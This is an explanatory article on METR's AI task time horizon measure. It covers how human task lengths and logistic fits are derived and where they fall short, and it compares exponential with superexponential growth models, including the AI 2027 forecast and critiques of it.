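# Exponential and superexponential growth in AI task horizons, and whether compute investment can sustain it

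## What a task time horizon is and how it is measured

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes an engineer an hour.

METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, proposed the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the time horizon of the leading ones had doubled about every seven months. Their chart became widely known outside the field, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits it with helping to build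 support for slowing AI development.

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test problems, offer no good way to compare GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, with o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Models now reach the top of a new benchmark quickly, and a percentage on one benchmark has no clear relation to a percentage on another. Time horizons put both models on a single scale by using the time humans need to complete tasks. GPT-2's horizon is measured in seconds, while o1's is more than half an hour.

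### Timing the people

Kwa and colleagues used 170 automatically scored tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each meant to take eight hours. METR wrote the remaining 66, called SWAA, because the oldest models fail everything longer than a minute. Each SWAA task is a single step that takes a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the nine-minute tasks is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading tool 30 times faster.

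The people timed were mostly contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating the other contractors' times. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits these times because they vary by factors. METR had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths. For RE-Bench, they fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

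The human times are therefore quite imprecise. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Excluding failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where more than half of the human attempts often fail.

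A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to both the people who maintained the code and contractors who had never seen it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and AI agents failed it in all 30 attempts. That result is baffling if the task is counted as five minutes long, but about what one would expect of the models of the time if it is counted as 93. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense is therefore best thought of as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who knows the project rather less.

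### From success rates to a horizon

METR tests AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output, and repeats this until the model submits an answer. In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Tasks come in families of near-variants, such as crosswords of different sizes. To keep large families from dominating the results, METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks the weight 1/√*n*.

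For each model METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near certainty on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. With logarithms to base 2, the probability *p* that the model completes a task of human length *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

For each model, the fitted values of *h* and *β* are those that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by *β*.

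To read off the horizon for some other probability *q*, set *p* = *q* and solve for the task length:

$$t_q = h \cdot 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.31, the number of times task length must halve to reach that success rate. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same curve gives the model a 65% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks.

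Real models look much like this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model when the paper came out, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

The 80% horizon deserves less trust than it usually gets. The fitted curve has only two free parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately, and results at one end affect the estimate at the other. METR's March note gives an example using Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and raised the 50% estimate. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

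Horizons at higher reliability levels cannot be measured in practice. The worked example's curve gives the one-hour model a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In a January note, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks among them (METR, 2026).

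The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's later set of 228 tasks by estimating the shape of the relation from the data. They found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises with task length between about two and 30 minutes. Elsewhere the relation is close to the straight line that METR assumes. A rise in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on the chart.

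### The result of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The line's slope gives a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249, and a later version of the paper gives 207 days. At that pace, horizons grow a little more than threefold a year. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, so the stricter threshold lowers the horizons but barely changes their growth rate.

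The paper extrapolated the trend and projected that the time horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. It also said that growth since 2024 might be faster than the long-run trend, but that there were too few models to distinguish this from noise.

Measurement error affects the doubling time less than it affects any single horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, or its contractors slow, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which barely changes the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation to account for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.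 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length would bend the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger contractors to the harder tasks, and METR acknowledges in its January note that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated, not measured. A consistent error in those estimates would distort the part of the chart where recent models fall. The task set has also changed since the paper. METR (2026) enlarged it in January, accepting a slight change in the quantity it was estimating, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced much longer tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

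### What a horizon does not mean

MIT Technology Review has said that people often misinterpret METR's time horizon chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI system can run by itself. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go where a person would write, test and look things up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore need only a fraction of that time. Nor does running for a week show that an agent has a week-long horizon. On METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done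 a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work between them. A task counts as long when its later steps depend on what happened in the earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes another fault.

A system with a two-hour horizon cannot do everything that takes a person less than two hours. The 50% success rate is a prediction averaged over many tasks, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely around it. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether such a system can complete a two-hour job therefore depends mostly on the job, and trying again will often not help.

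Measured horizons can be off by far more for kinds of task that METR's main tests don't cover. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found horizons of similar length for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on reading the screen. Even within software, the test tasks are less messy than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about eight percentage points beyond what task length alone would predict. But agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which is some reason to think that the growth trend applies to real work even if the horizon lengths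 do not.

### The doubling time and what drives it

Forecasts depend much more on the doubling time, and on whether it stays constant, than on the exact horizon measured today. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling they assumed. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the one-month horizon would arrive 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

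The pace of growth in time horizons depends partly on compute. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and developers increase it by buying or renting more and better chips and running them for longer. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of 10,000 or more for the most capable language models between GPT-2 and early 2025. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less training compute. *Effective compute* is the product of the two. If a developer uses four times as many operations as before, with a method that needs half as many for the same result, its effective compute increases eightfold.

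These inputs may not keep growing as they have. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues thought it unclear whether developers could expand compute by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though extra investment in algorithms would partly compensate. They also expected growth to speed up once horizons reached tens of hours, because AI systems would then take over a substantial share of AI research. They noted that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which growth with a fixed doubling time never reaches. The seven-month doubling time describes 2019 to 2025, and it could stay constant, shrink or grow after that.

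## The mathematics of exponential and superexponential growth

A time horizon with a constant doubling time grows at a rate proportional to its own size. With *H* for the time horizon and *t* for calendar time (in the formulas above, *t* was the length of a task), the growth equation and its solution are

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH, \qquad H(t) = H_0\,e^{kt}$$

Here *H*₀ is the initial horizon and *k* is the growth rate. The doubling time is (ln 2)/*k*, whether the horizon is one minute or one year. The horizon grows without limit, but it is finite on any given date.

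Growth is superexponential if the growth rate itself rises with the horizon. The simplest way to write this is to raise *H* to a power slightly above one:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

Dividing both sides by *H* to the power 1 + *ε* and integrating from time zero gives

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \varepsilon k H_0^{\varepsilon}\, t\right)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

The expression in brackets starts at one and falls steadily. It reaches zero, and the horizon becomes infinite, at

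$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon k H_0^{\varepsilon}}$$

This is the finite-time singularity. Any *ε* above zero produces one, though a very small *ε* can put it centuries away.

The same solution gives the time the horizon needs to grow from any value *H* to 2*H*:

$$T(H) = \frac{1-2^{-\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon k}\,H^{-\varepsilon}$$

Under this equation, each doubling of *H* takes 2^(−*ε*) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling. For a 10% reduction, *ε* is about 0.152.

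### When each doubling takes 10% less time

Suppose the horizon is five hours today, the next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. If *T*₁ is the length of the first doubling and *r* is the ratio between successive ones, here 0.9, then *n* doublings take

$$T_1\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}\right) = T_1\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

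Ten doublings take about 26 months, compared with 40 months if each took four. The horizon is then 5,120 hours, or roughly two and a half working years. As *n* increases, *rⁿ* approaches zero and the total time approaches *T*₁/(1 − *r*) = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months at a constant 4 per doubling | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
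| 3 | 40 hours | 12 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 160 hours | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 5,120 hours | 40 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 5.2 million hours | 80 | 35.1 |
| 30 | 5.4 billion hours | 120 | 38.3 |

The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart for most of the first year, but by the end the superexponential curve is doubling every few days.

The date of the singularity depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the singularity would come after 80 months, and at 15% it would come after 27. If the first doubling took five months, the singularity would come after 50 months instead of 40.

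A curve can also be superexponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If the logarithm of the horizon rises with the square of time, each doubling is shorter than the last, but the doublings' total duration grows without limit, so the horizon is finite on every date. The doubling time might also shrink to a floor of, say, two months, after which growth would be exponential. Shrinking doubling times alone are therefore not evidence for a singularity.

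### The AI 2027 curve and its starting point

The best-known use of the 10% rule is in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", defined there as an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its compute.

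One of their two models extrapolates the 80% time horizon, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. They disagreed far more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's, which Lifland put at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half.

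This disagreement matters little if growth is superexponential. With a constant doubling time, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold in about 45 months and Lifland's in about 73, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches them in about 29 and 37 months. The superexponential curve has a singularity at 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, around the end of 2028, so it crosses every finite threshold before then.

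In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. He noted that the formula *T*₁/(1 − *r*) does not contain the starting horizon, so one could start from a nanosecond, set the threshold at a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before 2030. A Reddit user had replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. When titotal entered a date in 2030 into the formula, he got a complex number, because the expression in brackets is negative by then. He granted that the curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but he wanted a strong reason for choosing such an unusual curve and found none in the forecast.

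The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. In their view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the systems already are, not on the date, so a system with a much shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings are slower.

Both sides could be right about the arithmetic because they hold different quantities fixed. In the growth equation, the singularity comes at 1/(*εkH*₀*ᵉ*). The reply fixes *k*, so this time depends on the starting horizon. Titotal fixed the length of the first doubling, as the model's code did, so *k* changes to compensate for a different starting horizon and the time of the singularity stays the same. With *k* fixed, a start at 15 nanoseconds would mean a first doubling of about 16 years and a singularity some 160 years away.

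The end date should not depend on the starting horizon if METR's human times are all too long by the same factor. Correcting them would lower every horizon by that factor without changing when the doublings happened or how long they took, so the date of the singularity would stay the same.

So I don't think the insensitivity itself is a mistake, but it does show that the date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. The forecasters gave the first doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months, which alone puts the singularity 25 to 90 months away. They fixed the shrinkage at 10%, which titotal also criticized, and Lifland added a range in a May 2025 update.

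### Calendar time and effective compute

The horizon can grow superexponentially in calendar time, in effective compute, or in both. If *C* is effective compute, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\ln H}{dt} = \frac{d\ln H}{d\ln C}\cdot\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the horizon. On the right, the first factor is the percentage increase in the horizon for each 1% increase in effective compute, and the second is the growth rate of effective compute. Growth is superexponential in effective compute when the first factor rises, so that each doubling of the horizon needs a smaller percentage increase in compute than the last. It is superexponential in calendar time when the product of the two factors rises.

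Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the next doubling of the horizon needs 2.15 times as much of it, which takes four months. If each doubling needs a 10% smaller increase in the logarithm of effective compute than the last, the one after that needs a factor of only 2.0. This takes 3.6 months if effective compute still grows tenfold a year, but four months if growth has slowed to eightfold a year, and more than five if it has slowed to fivefold. In the two slower cases, the horizon still grows superexponentially in the logarithm of effective compute, but its doubling time in months stays constant or lengthens.

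The doubling time can also fall because effective compute grows faster. If each doubling of the task horizon always takes 2.15 times as much effective compute, and growth in effective compute speeds up from tenfold to thirteenfold a year, the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.6. AI systems that accelerate research could have this effect even if long tasks become no easier to learn.

A singularity in effective compute also occurs at a finite amount of compute. In this example, the horizon becomes infinite once effective compute has grown about 2,150-fold. That takes 40 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 80 months if its logarithm grows half as fast. If effective compute levels off before it has grown 2,150-fold, the horizon stays finite.

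The AI 2027 model combined both kinds of acceleration. It measured progress in months of work at the 2024 pace, which its authors later described as a stand-in for effective compute, and applied the 10% rule to those months. It also assumed that AI assistance would speed up research, so that each calendar month would contain more 2024-months than the last. Even its "exponential" branch is therefore superexponential in calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic added a note in December 2025 saying that the label applies before research automation.

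This second layer made the model fit the past poorly. When Titotal ran the model backwards, its superexponential branch missed the historical horizons badly, partly because of the research speed-up. The speed-up was about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, which would mean that AI progress became more than 60% faster in those three years. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30%.

The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the *gain* from AI assistance, which is the multiplier minus one, but their code interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have run at 1.87 times its unassisted speed, but the code set it to 3.06 times. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later. It also made the superexponential branch fit the past much better and the exponential branch worse, though they admitted that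 this was largely luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

A rough check without any research speed-up supports them. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 with an 80% horizon of about two seconds. The 10% curve, traced back from 15 minutes in February 2025, reaches two seconds in mid-2019, about a year too early. A constant 4.5-month doubling time reaches it in late 2021, nearly a year and a half too late. Neither fits well, and the forecasters doubt that a two-second horizon means much.

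The corrections and improvements of the following months moved Lifland's median for this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the original's.

The horizon curve that most readers saw was drawn separately from the model, as a simplified illustration in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last. A bug was later found in that code as well. The curve has proved a poor description of everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google and finds the scenario's 80% horizons more than 100 times too long. Part of that gap comes from the kind of task. Lifland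 himself had assumed that a ten-year horizon on METR-style tasks might correspond to only six months of real work, a factor of 20, but the gap Naam reports is more than five times as large.

### Steady acceleration or a single change of slope

A trend that has become steeper on a log scale could reflect a doubling time that keeps shrinking, or a switch from one exponential trend to a faster one. The two patterns can look almost identical in past data but lead to very different forecasts.

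Two exponentials joined end to end closely match the last three years of the 10% curve, if the horizon is five hours today and the next doubling takes four months. Their doubling times are 7.0 months for the first 18 months and 5.1 months for the last 18. They meet the 10% curve at the beginning, middle and end of the three years, and never differ from it by more than 12%. Even a single exponential, with a doubling time of 5.9 months, differs from it by at most 40%. Both differences are smaller than the usual error on a model's horizon, which METR puts at about a factor of two in each direction.

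| | Today | In 12 months | In 24 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 5 hours | 52 hours | 2,100 hours | 19 million hours |
| Constant doubling time of 5.1 months | 5 hours | 26 hours | 130 hours | 660 hours |

If the 95% error on each model is a factor of two and the errors are independent, telling these two curves apart using the past three years of data would take roughly 100 leading models, even with both curves known in advance. An analyst who must also estimate the doubling times and the date of the change would need more. After another year, the curves would differ by a factor of two, which is only as large as the error on a single model.

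The newest measurements matter most for detecting a bend in the trend, but they are also the noisiest. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The point estimates imply a doubling time of less than two months, but the intervals overlap from about 5 to 20 hours, so these two measurements alone could not rule out much slower growth.

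Titotal made the same point with two three-parameter superexponential curves that fit METR's early data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A later statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a curve with a singularity, but the data barely changed the initial assumption about the singularity's date.

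Some errors can also look like acceleration, and more data of the same kind will not remove them. METR found in March 2026 that a setting in its curve-fitting had lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which makes the trend look steeper than it is. The scale can also produce a temporary speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than two-minute ones, so if a model's underlying ability improved steadily, its horizon would rise quickly through that range and then more slowly.

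Measuring growth by release dates can also make it look faster than it is if developers start releasing models sooner after finishing them. Suppose they used to hold a finished model for seven months and now hold it for one. Two models released 24 months apart would then have been finished 30 months apart, and a true doubling time of 7 months would look like 5.6. Lifland and Jurkovic first cited the shrinking delay as evidence for superexponential growth, but withdrew the argument after titotal objected that the delay counted against it. They also agreed with him that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. Their case for shrinking doubling times now rests mainly on what a very long time horizon would require of an AI system.

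## Arguments that growth must eventually become superexponential

On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fits past measurements about as well as a slight upward curve, so people who expect superexponential growth argue for it mainly from the nature of long tasks. Their arguments don't depend on AI speeding up AI research, which would be a separate cause of acceleration.

### The infinite horizon

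If developers one day build an AI that succeeds at least half the time on the tasks human experts can do, however long those tasks are, its 50% horizon will be infinite. An exponentially growing horizon is finite on every date, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such a system arrived.

Kwa and colleagues make this argument in an appendix to the later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They conclude that if such a system is possible, the trend has an asymptote at the date of its deployment. They note that an infinite horizon would mean only that the system could finish work that takes people arbitrarily long, not that its ability would be unlimited. They left the argument out of their forecast because they could not tell from their data whether each doubling should take 10% or 20% less time than the last.

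When the METR paper came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described a hypothetical AI that does ten-year tasks with almost perfect reliability but fails at 160-year tasks. If the horizon doubles every six months, the AI needs four doublings, or two years, to get from one to the other. Kokotajlo found it hard to see what it would still have to learn in that time. He argued that, at some point, a system that can manage ten years of work can manage any amount.

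The argument is valid, but it assumes that AI will match experts at tasks of every length, which may never happen. Someone who is confident that growth will stay exponential can instead conclude that AI will not reach that point, at least on its current path.

A very capable system might still have a finite horizon. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does ten years of software work, so an AI with a 200-year horizon would be far beyond any individual engineer. Chess engines kept improving long after they overtook the best players, and their ratings are still finite. Exponential growth would reach such long horizons fairly soon anyway. A five-hour horizon that doubles every four months passes ten working years after about 48 months and 160 working years after about 64.

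METR's definition of task length creates a further difficulty because it counts only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so METR's method would make it a seven-year task, even though almost everyone else who tried failed. An AI exactly as good as a typical expert mathematician would almost certainly fail too. Such an AI could match experts at every task length and still have a finite horizon, because the experts' own horizon is finite.

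METR calculated a horizon for its contractors using the same method as for the models. The result was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the bonuses encouraged people to abandon hard tasks and earn money on others. With a better pay scheme, the contractors' horizon would be longer but still finite.

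Kokotajlo accepted much of this in the discussion that followed. If the horizon means the longest tasks on which an AI does as well as people, it becomes infinite once the AI matches people at every length. If it means the longest tasks an AI can do at all, which is closer to METR's definition, then some unknown but finite horizon is enough to match the best humans. He ended up less convinced by the argument from definitions and more interested in whether long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do.

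Even if the horizon means parity with people, it need not reach infinity on a definite date. The AI Futures Project has used a toy model in which an AI and a person both make steady progress on a task. After *t* hours the AI has achieved *a*₀ + *at* and the person *h*₀ + *ht*. The AI starts ahead but progresses more slowly, so the person catches up after

$$T = \frac{a_0 - h_0}{h - a}$$

hours, and *T* is the AI's horizon. If *a* rises by a fixed amount each year, it equals *h* on a definite date, and the horizon becomes infinite. But if the gap between *h* and *a* halves every six months while the head start stays the same, the horizon doubles every six months forever. Both assumptions describe an AI that is catching up with people, and only one of them produces a singularity.

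The infinite-horizon argument therefore supports only the claim that if an AI ever succeeds at least half the time at every task length, growth must have become superexponential before then. It doesn't establish when that change would happen, so it gives no reason to expect shorter doubling times in the next few years. The horizon could double every four months until 2040 and then rise to infinity within a few weeks.

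### Whether longer tasks add less difficulty

An AI that can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour tasks must lack some skills, perhaps keeping track of which parts of the job it has finished or abandoning a plan that has stopped working. An AI that can do week-long tasks already has most of these skills, so it may need fewer new ones to do ten-week tasks, even though both steps are tenfold. If so, and if AI systems gain skills at a steady pace, later doublings of the horizon will take less time.

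To make this precise, let *D*(*x*) be the difficulty of a task for AI, where *x* is the base-2 logarithm of its length, and let *A* be the ability of the best system, on the same scale. The horizon *H* is the length at which difficulty equals ability, so *D*(log₂ *H*) = *A*. Differentiating with respect to calendar time gives

$$\frac{d\log_2 H}{dt} = \frac{dA/dt}{D'(\log_2 H)}$$

The left side is the number of doublings per year. When ability rises steadily, this number increases wherever *D* gets flatter, meaning that each doubling of length adds less difficulty than the previous one.

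If each doubling of the horizon adds 10% less difficulty than the last, the horizon follows the 10% curve in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. All the remaining doublings together then add only ten times as much difficulty as the next one, so the horizon becomes infinite once ability has risen by that amount. If difficulty instead rises more and more slowly but without a ceiling, for example with the square root of *x*, the horizon grows superexponentially but never becomes infinite.

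Employers use week-long work trials to choose staff for jobs that last years, which suggests that a person's success over a week helps predict their success over a year. An AI that could do a week of real work might also do a year of it by dividing the year into weeks and passing notes from one to the next.

Success on short tasks has been a much poorer guide to longer-term performance for AI systems than for people. By 2025, AI systems could pass many work trials but could do far fewer of the jobs. They also did well on short intelligence tests, but the scores predict an AI's usefulness much less well than they predict a person's career prospects. Some skills that long tasks require may also improve gradually, from half the human level to 60% and then 70%, without a sudden jump that lets an AI do much longer work.

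Dividing long work into short pieces helps less than it seems to. Ten independent one-week jobs still count as ten one-week tasks, so completing them doesn't demonstrate a ten-week horizon. If each week's work depends on the previous week's, an error in the first week can ruin the other nine. Tasks may even become harder to learn each time their length doubles, because examples of year-long projects are much scarcer than examples of hour-long ones.

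AI companies may be an exception. Their field moves so quickly that probably few of their projects last much longer than a year, and the work may divide unusually well into short pieces. In that case, the horizon could grow superexponentially for AI research while growing more slowly for other kinds of work.

Nguyen and Fithian come closest to a direct test. The curve they fitted to METR's tasks is an estimate of *D*, and it is close to a straight line from 30 minutes up to the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. If difficulty were levelling off within that range, the curve should flatten at the long end, but it does not. They see no reason to assume that the line stays straight for longer tasks, and they think it could become unusually flat or unusually steep.

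The argument is also about real work, which METR's tasks resemble only partly. Its day-long tasks are more like a work trial than an ordinary day at a job. Lifland assumed that, for very long tasks, the measured horizon is 20 times the length of real work an AI can do. At that ratio, an AI would need a measured horizon of about 800 hours to do a real 40-hour week. A five-hour horizon that doubles every four months would take almost two and a half years to reach 800 hours. If growth accelerates only once AI can do a week of real work, the measured trend would therefore not change until then.

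Superexponential growth in the long run is plausible if long projects mostly reuse the same skills, but this is a guess about tasks that METR's suite did not contain. The argument is a reason to watch for the trend to bend upward in the next few years, but it does not establish the task length at which this should happen.

### Constant error rates

A long task offers more opportunities for a fatal mistake. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task. This is the same mathematics as radioactive decay. If the failure rate is *λ*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

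$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The 50% horizon is the length at which this equals one half. Taking logarithms gives

$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon at every success rate, including 50%. Ord pointed out that this would explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80%. It also explains why an AI that can do one day's work can't be counted on to do two. If its chance of completing each day's work is 50%, its chance of completing both days' work is only 25%.

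If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon that was a quarter of the 50% horizon, not far from the predicted 32%. Ord judged that his constant-rate curve fitted METR's data about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two, but he called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

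*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the equivalent formula for a task made of separate steps. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is roughly ln *s*/ln *p*. Its 50% horizon is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. Tiny gains on short tests can therefore correspond to large gains on long tasks.

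Whether this argument implies superexponential growth depends on how the errors decline. If the error rate halves every seven months, accuracy goes from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, and the horizon doubles every seven months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If accuracy instead rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month, it reaches 100% after ten months, and the horizon becomes infinite. Each doubling then takes about half as long as the last, which is much faster acceleration than in the 10% curve. A constant doubling time of seven months fits the first pattern.

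### What error recovery changes

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can afford to make more of them. If it makes mistakes at rate *λ* and repairs a share *c* before they do lasting damage, its horizon is

$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda(1-c)}$$

Repairing 90% of mistakes makes the horizon ten times as long as repairing none, and repairing 95% makes it 20 times as long. The time an AI spends on repairs does not shorten its horizon, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people.

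AI models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. More than a third of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 failures.

If the share of mistakes an agent misses halves at regular intervals, however, better recovery only makes the exponential steeper. Suppose the rate of mistakes halves every seven months and the missed share halves every 14. When recovery starts to improve, the horizon's doubling time drops from seven months to 4.7 and then stays there. On a chart, that single drop could look like the beginning of superexponential growth.

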